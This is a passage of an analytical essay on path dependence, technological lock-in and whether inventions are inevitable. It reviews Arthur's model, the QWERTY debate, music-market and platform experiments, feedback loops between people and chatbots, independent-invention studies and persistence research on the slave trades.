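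Until that point the lead moves up or down by one with equal probability, like the winnings of a gambler who bets on coin tosses. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* treats the process as a random walk between two absorbing barriers, meaning points from which the walk cannot return. If A is ahead by x, and the barriers are at a lead of three for either side, then:

P(A wins) = (x + 3) / 6

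expected number of further adopters before one side wins = 9 − x²

At the start x is 0, so each option has a 1/2 chance of winning and the contest lasts nine adopters on average. A head start of one adopter raises A's chance to 2/3, and a head start of two raises it to 5/6.

Suppose six people choose in turn between technologies A and B, and three prefer each. A wins permanently if the three who prefer it choose first, and B wins permanently if the other three do. Someone who knew all about the people but not the order in which they chose could not predict the winner. Each person makes a sensible private choice, and together these choices settle which technology wins, even though none of them chose that outcome.

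That outcome need not be bad. If the market stayed evenly split, the hundred-and-first person would get 10 + 50 = 60 from their favourite. If B instead took a lead of six adopters to three and everyone afterwards chose B, that person would get 8 + 97 = 105 from B, even if they preferred A.

In Arthur's model, the order in which people arrive makes no lasting difference when returns are constant or diminishing. People always choose the technology they prefer if returns are constant, and switch to whichever technology is behind if returns are diminishing. In both cases, each technology's market share approaches one half. Arthur also found that when returns increase at first, both technologies can survive if the improvements from use eventually run out.

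Tastes can also outweigh luck, which decides the result only when a few early adopters can override people's preferences. Suppose 60% of adopters prefer A. If a lead of three is enough to change people's choices, A wins about 77% of the time and the minority's favourite wins the rest. But if people value their favourite at 28 and the other option at 8, only a lead of 21 changes anyone's choice, and A wins more than 99.9% of the time.

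A bad result can occur without chance. Suppose everyone initially values A at 10 and B at 8, but each adopter adds 1 to the value of A and would add 3 to the value of B. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone else. The tenth person gets 19, but would have got 35 from B if the first nine had chosen it. The same thing would happen in every rerun of history, so this is convergence rather than accident, even though all of these people would have agreed to avoid it.

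### What a small push can do

In the model, steering the outcome costs little at the beginning. If the first person to arrive prefers B, anyone who wants A to win can pay that person slightly more than 2 to take A. A then leads by one instead of trailing by one, and its chance of winning rises from 1/3 to 2/3. Once B leads by 50, even someone who prefers A would have to be paid more than 48 to choose it, and a single payment would achieve nothing, because B would still lead by 49. Arthur concluded that small subsidies cannot revive a technology that has lost, but large ones can tip the whole market and drive out the winner.

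Nobody has much experience with either technology early on, when a small push could decide which one wins. By the time people have found out which is better, most of them already use the same one. Arthur also assumes that nobody owns the technologies, which leaves out the people most likely to push. In a real market, both technologies have backers with money, and the richer backer may gain the early lead. The lead would then come from one firm's choice, though it could still be an accident for everyone else.

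Arthur suggested that the petrol car might owe its dominance to an early accident. Steam and electric cars were serious competitors in the 1890s, and petrol seems to have gained its decisive lead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better than the steam cars of the day. Manufacturers such as Ransom Olds then switched to petrol. An engineering study for NASA concluded in 1970 that it was feasible to build a steam car that weighed about the same as a petrol car and had no higher fuel costs. The study gives Arthur's suggestion some support, but it compared petrol engines that millions of people had used with steam engines that existed only on paper. Clocks are a clearer example, since the direction of the hands makes no difference to how well a clock works. The hands of the fifteenth-century clock in Florence cathedral turn anticlockwise, but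 clockmakers stopped using that direction after about 1550.

### The dispute over QWERTY

The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In Arthur's account, Christopher Sholes found in 1873 that an alphabetical keyboard made the type bars jam, so he rearranged the letters to make the bars come up from different directions in most words. Remington made about a thousand of his machines. August Dvorak brought out a rival layout in 1932, which Arthur says was reported to be 35% faster, but few people adopted it.

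The economic historian Paul David made the case famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), which argued that the spread of touch typing had locked in the QWERTY keyboard layout. Employers wanted machines that most typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had, so each additional QWERTY typist or machine gave others more reason to choose QWERTY.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the typing experiments and ergonomic studies in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's layout. Other parts of the story are also in doubt. The BBC's *How did the qwerty keyboard become so popular?* traces the layout to telegraph operators. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, blame David's article for entrenching misconceptions about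 the keyboard in many people's minds.

If Liebowitz and Margolis are right, QWERTY is no longer an example of a market choosing badly. It could still be an example of accident, because a different layout that was equally good might have won. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History*, separate these two claims by distinguishing three degrees of path dependence:

- In first-degree path dependence, an early decision has lasting effects, but nothing about the result is inefficient. A country that drives on the left because its carts once did is in this position.
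- In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret the result, but they could not have done better with what they knew when they chose. A town might build its harbour in a bay that later turns out to silt up.
- In third-degree path dependence, people knew of a better option that they could have had, and still ended up with the worse one.

Only the third degree of path dependence is a remediable error, and only it conflicts with the view that markets work well. In *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996), Liebowitz and Margolis called this strong claim the "juicy version" of the theory, since it implies that markets cannot be trusted. Large errors of this kind are likely to be rare. If a keyboard made typists 35% faster, a large employer could pay to retrain its staff and still profit.

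This is a sensible standard for judging a market, but it's too narrow for judging the course of civilisation. Two equally efficient ways of organising society might differ in who holds power, so even first-degree path dependence can matter a great deal. Second-degree cases may be worse, because if the harm takes two hundred years to appear, nobody could have known better at the time. In many of these cases, there is also no equivalent of the employer who retrains typists. Nobody can collect the gains from giving a whole civilisation better values, so nobody has a commercial reason to pay for the change.

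### Eight versions of the same music market

Historians cannot rerun the 1890s to see whether steam cars win, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) came close to rerunning history with songs in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. Visitors to their website could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest were divided among eight separate "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. The worlds had the same songs and the same kind of visitors, and all the download counts started at zero, so they served as eight histories with the same starting point.

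The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 14,341 participants in all and about 700 in each world. The first experiment lasted 69 days and showed the songs in random order, while the second lasted 83 days and listed them by popularity. They used a song's popularity among the visitors who saw no download counts as a measure of its quality.

Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among visitors who chose independently, and the same song did well in some worlds and badly in others. Both effects were larger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. To someone who saw only one world, its hits would have looked predictable, because people there agreed so much about which songs were good. Comparing it with the other seven would have shown how much of that agreement was luck.

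The larger effects in the second experiment are harder to interpret than the basic result. A ranked list shows what others chose, but it also puts popular songs where people look first. The participants also differed. About 36% were female in the first experiment and 74% in the second, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much. The basic result has neither problem, because the site assigned visitors at random within each experiment. Salganik and Watts (2009) later found similar results with a different pool of participants.

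A follow-up, *Leading the Herd astray*, tested whether someone could redirect such a market on purpose. The experimenters showed some of the 12,207 participants the popularity ranking upside down. For most songs the false popularity gradually became real, at least for a while. The inversion did not hold for the market as a whole, partly because the songs people liked most recovered their popularity.

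### Markets that found the better platform

In 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tried to produce QWERTY-style lock-in in the laboratory and failed. Participants in groups of four, with two people of each type, like buyers and sellers, chose between two platforms, or marketplaces. Everyone wanted to be where the other type was, with as few rivals of their own type as possible. In the first five rounds of each 15-round contest, only one platform was open, usually the worse one. After that, people could choose freely.

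The payoffs in Heggedal and Helland's *Platform Selection in the Lab* (2014) show why a group might have got stuck on the worse of two platforms. In one version of the experiment, each person earned 7 points a round after fees if all four were on the worse platform and 9 if all four were on the better one. Someone who moved to the better platform alone earned only 1, so nobody wanted to go first, although all four would have gained by moving together.

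The 80 participants still moved, and in all 60 contests the market ended up on one platform, never the worse one. According to a summary from Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), the better platform took 90% of the market within four rounds of opening, even when it charged the higher fee. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the danger of a QWERTY "lies more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace".

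That claim is stronger than the experiment supports. Bozzo (2009) objected that the experiment's payoffs leave out some sources of increasing returns, such as learning by using. The worse platform had five rounds to itself but did not improve during them, although a real technology might have. If it had gained a point for every past use, the newcomer would have faced a rival that kept improving, as in Arthur's model.

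Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with students at a Norwegian business school. With the original payoffs they got almost the same result, and the better platform's share stayed above 80% after the first few free rounds. They then raised one payoff on the worse platform from 13 points to 24. It went to a person who was the only one of their type there, with both members of the other type, like a lone seller with two buyers. This did not change anyone's best response to what the others were doing, but in one version of the game the better platform's share fell below 30% in the final ten rounds. People were also 9 to 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better platform if the other had started with a monopoly, although this effect was less certain with the original payoffs.

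These failures show that a group can miss the outcome all its members prefer without getting locked in to another one. With the changed payoff, 27% of participants switched platforms from one round to the next, compared with 4% under the original payoffs, and hardly any group settled on one platform. Heggedal and Helland attribute this to simple learning, with people repeating whatever had recently paid well and occasional large profits drawing some of them back to the worse platform.

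Heggedal, Helland and Joslin later made the choice of platform irreversible in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2016). People readily followed others who had switched, but they were more reluctant to switch first than theory predicted.

### Why the two kinds of experiment differ

The music and platform experiments seem to give opposite answers about whether early luck decides who wins, mostly because participants faced different kinds of choices. On the platforms, one option was better for all four players, and they could see this in the payoff table. The songs had no such ranking, because tastes differed and many songs were about equally good. Nobody had time to hear them all, and the median participant listened to just one, so download counts strongly affected which songs people heard at all.

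Participants in the platform experiment also had ten free rounds in which to correct a mistake. In the music market, each person took part only once, and their downloads added to a count that influenced the next person. The music market was therefore much closer to Arthur's line of people who cannot change their minds, although more downloads do not make a song better to listen to.

The results that can be compared agree fairly well. The very best songs usually succeeded in every world, as the better platform did in every market. Luck determined which option won when the options were close in quality, or when people could not see their quality before choosing. The choices that matter for the long-run future, such as how to govern a world with AGI, seem more like the songs than the platforms, because people disagree about what would count as better and get few chances to try the alternatives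 first.

### People and chatbots learning from each other

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, learns from text and feedback that people produce. People then learn from the model, and some of what they write becomes training data for the next one. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop could entrench false beliefs.

Their mathematical model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person keeps taking measurements, which contain random errors. The AI combines everyone's current estimates and tells them all the result. People treat it as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions, and so they count the same measurements twice. In the next round the AI learns from those inflated beliefs. If λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and λ₂ is the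 weight each person gives to the AI's, the loop feeds on itself when:

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Everyone eventually reaches the true value below this threshold, but above it the group becomes ever more confident in a wrong one. With 100 people and both weights at 0.11, the product is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21, so old evidence counts for 21% more each time it goes round the loop. After ten trips it counts nearly seven times as much as it did at first, and the errors in the earliest measurements outweigh everything people observe later. With both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81 and the repeated evidence fades away.

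Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak, but how weak it is depends on how the AI combines opinions. If it took an average, giving each of the 100 people a weight of 1/100, the product would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. The theorem also doesn't specify the size of the error, so a group that settles on 10.01 when the truth is 10 counts as having locked in a false belief. Nobody in the model notices the double counting, whereas real people can check facts against sources that the AI has not influenced.

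Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They used a small language model to simulate 100 people with opinions on a topic from an internet debating forum, and an authority that read all their opinions and reported a summary. On each of four topics, the simulated people started with varied views and ended up clustered near one extreme. One group's average position moved from near the middle of the scale to about 0.9 out of 1. The simulated people had instructions to consult the authority and received no new evidence from the world. The loop can therefore work in words as well as in equations, but the simulation is weak evidence about humans because copies of one language model may share a tendency to drift the same way.

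The real-world test used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward when a model trained on newer human data replaces an old one.

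The first prediction was only half right, as variety on these subjects fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The second had more support. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three version changes in the data, though other measures gave conflicting results for one of them. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after an update, but only two results were statistically significant.

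Even a clear downturn would not show that the loop caused it, because a new version may be better at some tasks than others, and people may change what they ask for. Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the drops happened and describe the evidence as preliminary. They suggest randomised trials, such as one using a browser extension to alter a chatbot's answers for some users. Such a trial could show whether the answers narrow people's ideas, but showing that later models then learn the narrower ideas and pass them on would take at least one more round of training.

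### From hours to centuries

The platform experiments lasted about 75 minutes, the music markets less than three months each, and the WildChat data cover a year. The process in Arthur's model depends on the number of decisions rather than the time they take, so these short periods are less of a problem than they seem. Nine adopters could choose in an afternoon, or over a century if they were states deciding which alliance to join.

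The short studies leave out options that arrive later. Arthur's adopters choose between A and B forever, and the music site offered the same 48 songs throughout. Over longer periods, new options appear and make earlier outcomes less important. VHS beat Betamax as the format for home video, but it hardly matters now because discs and streaming then replaced tape. An early accident can outlast the technology it began with if the designers of the next technology have a reason to copy it. QWERTY has lasted more than 150 years because people already knew the layout when each new machine arrived, from the electric typewriter to the phone.

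People can also undo lock-in together when none of them could do it alone. Sweden drove on the left until 3 September 1967, when the government moved all traffic to the right on a single day. Small subsidies to individual drivers could not have done that. Arthur's model has no government, and lock-in there means that separate decisions and small incentives can't change the outcome. Whether lock-in would survive an organised attempt to end it depends on how much people want to change and whether anyone has the power to coordinate them.

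The experiments also had no rival groups that could displace one another; the eight music worlds, for example, never interacted. If a society locks in a practice that makes it much poorer or weaker, its neighbours might replace it, and this selection would erase the accident. But selection can take thousands of years to remove a small handicap, and it does not act on harmless accidents such as the direction clock hands turn. If the whole world adopts a harmful practice, no society without it remains to replace the others, so the practice could last until somebody inside the system decides to change it.

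## Whether the record of invention shows technologies to be inevitable

In Arthur's model, adopters choose between two technologies that already exist. Early luck can decide which one wins, but the model doesn't explain where the options come from. If every society would eventually arrive at the same inventions, luck might decide only details such as the layout of a keyboard.

In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend a strong version of the view that technologies are inevitable. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can only delay. Whatever anyone chooses now, they expect people to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and in much the same way. They have a commercial interest in this conclusion, because they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy,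 and their essay ends by inviting engineers to apply for jobs there.

Their argument runs as follows:

- Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses.
- Once the prerequisites exist, the invention follows quickly, and often several people make it independently.
- Societies that have no contact with each other end up with the same basic technologies, because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
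- People can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but they cannot give it up.
- AI that replaces workers will have such advantages over AI that only assists them, so somebody will build it.

The evidence that the same technologies would have been invented in any case is much better than the evidence that they would have arrived in the same order or in the same way.

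### What dependence on earlier inventions shows

Inventions depend on one another, and this is easy to document. Étienne Fortier-Dubois describes in the magazine Asterisk how he built a "tech tree" of history, a diagram of over 1,550 technologies, from stone tools to driverless taxis, with more than 1,700 links between them.

The links between technologies show that a technology can't arrive before its prerequisites, but not that it will arrive soon after them. An hourglass needs blown glass, which craftsmen in the Middle East could make about 2,000 years ago, and it works much like a water clock, which is older than blown glass. Yet the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338, a few decades after Europeans began building mechanical clocks. Earlier hourglasses may have left no trace, but a gap of some 1,300 years is hard to reconcile with the claim that inventions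 quickly follow their prerequisites.

Barnett and colleagues give a much shorter gap for GPT-4, one of OpenAI's language models. They estimate that enough computing power to train it first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022. By then, OpenAI and its rivals were already spending heavily on larger models, whereas nobody in the first century was waiting for glass so they could make an hourglass. How soon a technology is invented after it becomes possible seems to depend on how many people want it and know that they want it.

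The tree also records only the routes people took. Samuel Colt's revolver inspired the astronomer Pierre Janssen's "photographic revolver" of 1874, which took pictures in quick succession. Janssen's device inspired Étienne-Jules Marey's photographic gun, which probably inspired Thomas Edison's movie camera. A world without revolvers might still have had films, since Eadweard Muybridge photographed a galloping horse in 1878 with a row of separate cameras.

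The number of possible technologies is enormous. *Technology as a Search Problem* (Potter, 2026) repeats a calculation by the economist Matt Clancy, who started from the 272 named equations that Wikipedia listed for regularities in nature. If a technology either uses or doesn't use each regularity, there are 2^272 combinations, about 76 times the usual estimate of the number of atoms in the universe. This might suggest that two independent histories would hardly ever produce the same inventions.

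But inventors don't search at random. If each piece of information rules out half the remaining possibilities, 272 pieces are enough to single out one combination. Nineteenth-century inventors who wanted to fly knew from birds and from physics that they needed lifting surfaces, propulsion and a means of control. Clancy adds in *Are Technologies Inevitable?* that the useful part of the space of possible combinations may be small even if the whole is vast. The size of the space is therefore weak evidence of whether histories converge.

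### How often inventors duplicate each other

Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the patent office for almost identical telephones.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions made independently by more than one person. One was the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. In a passage quoted by Kelly (2010), they asked whether the railway and the electric motor did not make the electric railway inevitable. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton counted 261 cases. He held that independent discovery by several people is normal, and that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining. Barnett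 and colleagues rely on this claim.

A list of duplicates can't support it, however long the list is, because it doesn't show how many discoveries had only one discoverer. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that tried to measure the rate:

- Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians and scientists in 1966. Although 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, only 1.2% said this had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through on average, the risk per project was about 2.5%.
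- Hill and Stein used a database in which biologists register protein structures before publication. Between 1999 and 2017, separate teams had worked on the same or closely related structures in 2.9% of cases.
- Painter and colleagues looked at 3,488 technical terms that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and that later papers used again. More than one paper introduced the term in the same year in 5.6% of cases, though some of these papers may have shared an author.
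- Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds studied disputes between American inventors who claimed the same invention. There were 1,329 decisions between 1998 and 2014, which Clancy compares with about 6.3 million patents, for a rate of about 0.02%.

These rates are far lower than Merton's claim would suggest. Clancy uses them to estimate how long a discovery would be delayed if the original discoverer gave up. If the chance that somebody else makes the discovery is p every year, the probability that nobody has made it after n years is (1 − p)^n.

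| Chance of rediscovery per year | Still missing after 20 years | Still missing after 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 99.6% | 96% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 12% | almost 0% |

Clancy concentrates on twenty years, which suits questions about research policy. Over two centuries, even a 2.5% chance per year makes rediscovery almost certain. The average wait at that rate is forty years, which is short for a civilisation that lasts a hundred thousand years. The calculation assumes that people keep looking. If researchers lose interest in a question, the chance may fall to nearly zero and stay there.

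Important discoveries also attract more people. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins received almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that the main lines of science and technology are fairly robust, but the smaller developments that branch from them are not. Ideas whose importance nobody can see in advance are the most fragile, because few people work on them.

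Brian Potter, who writes about the history of engineering, found much higher rates among famous inventions. For *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, he took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for independent attempts at each one. He counted written designs that could plausibly have worked, such as a 1926 patent for a kind of transistor. He left out apparent copies, such as the vulcanised rubber of Thomas Hancock, who had studied a sample of Charles Goodyear's. Of all the inventions, 105 (55%) had at least two independent efforts, and 72 (38%) had more than one success or near-success.

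Potter's result fits Clancy's picture of a robust trunk, and the rate varied little by decade or type of invention. But even among inventions famous enough for a timeline, most had no second inventor who came close. Some of these would have had a second inventor if the first had failed, because people usually stop working on a problem once they hear that somebody has solved it.

A more basic limit on this evidence is that the duplicate inventors had much the same knowledge. Hall and Héroult both knew the chemistry of the 1880s and could produce an electric current. If Hall had died as a boy, the world would still have had cheap aluminium, but we can't infer from this whether a history that diverged in 1500 would have had that chemistry by 1886.

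When rivalry between states cuts scientists off from one another, their research diverges. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose study Clancy also reviews, found that citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85% after the First World War began. Paper titles from the two sides also became steadily less similar until the war ended. During the Cold War, American and Soviet mathematicians specialised in different subjects. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, was stuck on one problem for twenty years and asked everyone in America who might help, but Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on similar problems.

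It's less clear that either side missed anything fundamental. When the Soviet Union collapsed and its mathematicians could emigrate, the number of American papers and the citations to them didn't change much. The most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain earlier, or mathematicians on both sides may have found them.

### Inventions that nobody made

Every study of past inventions starts from things that somebody did invent. Suppose 100 important inventions are possible, two teams work independently on each one, and each team has a 50% chance of success. On average, both teams succeed in 25 cases, only one succeeds in 50, and neither succeeds in 25. Historians would know of 75 inventions, a third of them with two inventors. That is close to the share in Potter's sample, yet a quarter of the possible inventions would be missing without anyone knowing it. The real number of teams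 and their chances of success are unknown, so we can't work out from Potter's figures how many inventions are missing from our own history.

An invention that seems to have been missed may never have been within reach. Hero of Alexandria described a metal sphere that spun when steam escaped from it, which people sometimes take as evidence that the ancient world nearly had the steam engine. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, cites an estimate that James Watt's engine produced a quarter of a million times more torque than Hero's device. The blog's author also asks why nobody reinvented such a simple turbine in the seventeenth or eighteenth century if it would have been useful.

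Other inventions existed and then disappeared. Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody seems to have built anything as complex until at least the fourteenth century AD. This gap is good evidence against a fixed timetable but weak evidence against convergence, since complex gearing did eventually return.

### The Aztecs and the Spanish

Isolated societies are a better test of inevitability than simultaneous inventors, who share a stock of knowledge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had developed separately from those of Europe for over 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues point out that both the Aztecs and the Spanish had irrigation, terraced fields, cities on a grid, the number zero, dyed cotton, money and monumental stone buildings. Both also had a monarch, a hereditary nobility, tax officials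 and a professional army.

These similarities are striking and probably not all due to chance. But they amount to one comparison between two hemispheres, since the Spanish had borrowed much of what they had from other societies. Zero, for example, reached Spain from India through the Arab world. The choice of societies matters too. Any two empires will have rulers, officials and armies, because that is what makes them empires. Aboriginal Australians had been separate from the peoples of Eurasia for far longer than Native Americans had, and they had no metalworking, writing or states when British settlers arrived in 1788.

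A determinist can answer that Australia had fewer people and few plants or animals suited to farming. This is reasonable, and Barnett and colleagues claim convergence only for societies that face similar problems and constraints. But then geography and population size explain some of what they attribute to the logic of technology.

Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions that civilisations made independently. Drago (2025) focuses on this example in *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute. Mesoamerican craftsmen put wheels on small figures, which Drago calls toys, but nobody there used wheels for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs. The Maya built raised, paved roads, one of them more than sixty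 miles long, but had no carts to use on them.

Drago concludes that either civilisations can choose which technologies to pursue or the best solution does not always appear. The example supports the second possibility better than the first, because nobody knows of a decision to reject carts. It also shows that a society can have an invention without using it widely, and wide use mattered more to the history of Mexico than the invention itself.

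Mexico City is full of cars today, which could be taken to show that the wheel was bound to arrive eventually. Drago objects that this reasoning makes the theory impossible to refute, since any missing technology might still arrive later. The objection is fair if the theory has no time limit. The cars also came from outside, so they show that a useful technology spreads, not that every society would invent it. For the theory to hold for humanity as a whole, though, spreading may be enough. If one society invents something that gives it a large advantage, others will copy it or fall behind, as Dafoe argues about armies and guns.

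### Which societies count as evidence

Matthijs Maas, who studies the governance of new technologies, argues in *No True Scotland* (2026) against setting aside awkward examples because they come from premodern societies, as determinists sometimes do. His examples of unusual paths include the stick charts of Pacific navigators and Cahokia, a complex hierarchical society in North America that had no writing. Earlier in the same series, which is about technological contingency, he answered the objections that such differences concerned only frivolous technologies, followed entirely from local materials and needs, or led nowhere.

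Maas considers what could make a society a "true" technological civilisation. If the test is a list of achievements such as stone monuments and standing armies, the claim that all civilisations converged on those achievements is circular. If the test is lasting art, it favours people who built in stone. The Kushan empire put up wooden towers 400 to 700 feet tall near modern Peshawar in the second century, but lightning eventually burned them down. Judging societies by how well they treated their people would exclude many inventive but oppressive states, and judging them by how long they lasted favours survivors.

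The most serious proposal is to count only societies that contributed to the industrial revolution. The economist Robert Heilbroner, whom Maas quotes, thought technical change became more orderly under capitalism because an "economic force field" guides how people apply it. Maas replies that historians disagree about what caused the industrial revolution. If the cause was cheap coal, the history of mining matters most. If it was the exchange of ideas, printing matters more. If it was a culture that valued improvement, particular earlier technologies may hardly matter. Until this dispute is settled, nobody can say which societies were on the right path.

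This is a good case against discarding the evidence, but it doesn't settle how much weight to give it. Maas accepts that we can learn more about modern innovation from recent societies. Heilbroner may also be right that markets push inventors towards the same solutions more strongly than older institutions did. That is hard to test because modern industrial societies trade, spy on one another and read the same journals, and every industrial revolution after the first copied an earlier one.

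### Petrov, Arkhipov and movable type

Some critics of inevitability point to individuals instead of societies. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not report an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, another Soviet officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to fire a nuclear torpedo while American ships were dropping depth charges around his submarine.

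Nobody knows what would have happened otherwise. Petrov's superiors might have waited for radar to confirm the attack, and one torpedo might not have started a full nuclear war. But even a modest chance of such a war refutes the claim that the course of civilisation was fixed in 1983. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that inventions are inevitable, because the missiles and the warning system existed whatever Petrov did. The descendants of any survivors might have rebuilt the same technologies centuries later, but if nobody had survived, there would have been no further inventions. Societies therefore converge on the same technologies only if civilisation survives, and individuals have sometimes affected whether it does.

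When many people want a solution, a delay in one laboratory gives another the chance to find it, which brings diverging histories closer together again. This weakens the more ambitious objection that many small accidents and delays add up and move histories further apart over time. The objection works better for obscure ideas than for things like cheap lighting, which inventors in every industrial country were trying to produce.

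China and Europe both developed movable type, but at different times and with different effects. Chinese printers had it about four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg began printing in Europe. Chinese writing needs thousands of characters, so a full set of type was expensive to make and slow to use. The Latin alphabet needs only a few dozen letters, and in Europe printing spread within decades and helped to change religion, science and politics.

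Drago's best point is that the order of inventions is not always fixed. Someone who can build a bigger bow does not need to do so before building a bigger shield, and nothing in the logic of technology requires tools for breaking into computers to come before tools for defending them. Where neither of two inventions depends on the other, funding and effort can decide which comes first. Clancy, drawing on the research on innovation, similarly thinks that policy can have a large influence on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, but that the major kinds of technology will tend to show up eventually.

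### From past inventions to full automation

Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning a room to illustrate the advantage of full automation. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be there, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They think the same is true of nearly every job, and that countries that refuse to automate will therefore fall far behind.

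The record of invention partly supports the view that technologies are inevitable. Several people are most likely to make the same discovery independently when everyone can see its importance in advance, and few goals have been as visible or as well funded as AI that can do human work. If one company gave up, others would almost certainly continue.

But the inventors in these studies were not trying to coordinate. Aluminium smelting would have been developed even if Charles Martin Hall had died young, but we can't infer from this that it would have survived a joint ban by all the industrial governments. Full automation also requires more than invention. Firms, hospitals and armies must use the machines in place of people, and Mexico's wheeled figures show that a device can exist without being widely used. Competition may push organisations to automate, but in that case the argument for inevitability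 rests mainly on competition rather than on the record of invention.

Drago asks why a company needs to recruit people to bring about the inevitable. His question doesn't quite expose an inconsistency, because Barnett and colleagues accept that people can hasten or delay full automation and want to hasten it. His stronger complaint is that their claim narrows over the essay, from technologies in general to those that offer a decisive advantage. If the only sign that a technology was decisive is that people adopted it, no example could count against the claim. To test it, someone would have to judge how large a technology's advantage is before knowing whether people adopted it.

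### The same inventions in different hands

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that every device is inevitable, including AI that can do all human work, who controls it could still depend on particular events. Bell and Gray would each have given the world a telephone, but the patent, and the company that grew out of it, went to Bell after a legal dispute in which the timing of the two filings played a part.

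*Water Above the Ocean*, a self-described technodeterminist's reply to the Mechanize essay, uses the British Empire to argue that the way an inevitable change happens still matters. Britain was too small to govern distant colonies forever, so their independence was inevitable. The American colonies broke away quickly, and Americans still have unusually strong protection for free speech because of the priorities of the 1780s. Canada and Australia became independent gradually and peacefully. In India, independence displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands, and the country still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours.

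Technology also narrows the range of values a society is likely to hold. According to the same reply, societies that farmed with ploughs, which reward physical strength, became more patriarchal than those that farmed with hoes. If so, knowing which tool a region would use would have helped predict the position of women there centuries later. But individual societies can still differ greatly despite such a tendency, and a world that builds AGI once will get only one result.

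The reply's author worries about AI because of technodeterminism and, like Kulveit and colleagues, fears that a government may stop treating its citizens well once it no longer needs their work. Even with the same inventions, how it treats them could depend on rights they secured beforehand.

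## Statistical studies of how long historical events leave their mark

If rights that people win in one century can still protect them in a later one, places with different pasts should still differ long after the events that made them different. Economists test this in persistence studies, which trace present conditions to events in the distant past. Cioni, Federico and Vasta (2022), in *Persistence studies*, examined 75 such articles published in ten leading economics journals since 2001.

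A researcher finds an old event that affected some places more than others, then compares those places today. The researcher has to account for other differences between the places, such as climate or distance from the sea, and for why the event affected some more than others, since this is rarely random. If slave raiders preferred poor villages, for example, those villages might be poor today even if the raids had no lasting effect. *Persistence a critical review* (2023), a report on the website of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, divides the work into three tasks: finding a robust correlation, showing that the old event caused it, and identifying how the effect persisted to the present.

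### Slaves, silver, ploughs and pogroms

In *The Long-term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008), Nathan Nunn compared 52 African countries. Traders took nearly 20 million people out of Africa by four routes, according to Harvard Magazine's *Slavery's Sway*. Nunn estimated how many people each region lost between 1400 and 1900 by combining the numbers shipped from African ports with records of the captives' ethnic groups, which he used to work out where they came from. He describes this method in *Shackled to the Past* (2008). The regions that lost the most people are the poorest today. In one of his main estimates, a country with average income would have been about 50% richer in 2000 if its losses had been lower by one standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between a country and the average.

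Nunn also checked whether slavers had gone to places that were already poor. The historical evidence suggested the opposite, since the trades drew heavily on densely populated and fairly prosperous areas. He then used distance from the overseas slave markets as an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect the outcome only through the cause under study. Countries that lost more people because they were closer to the markets are also poorer today.

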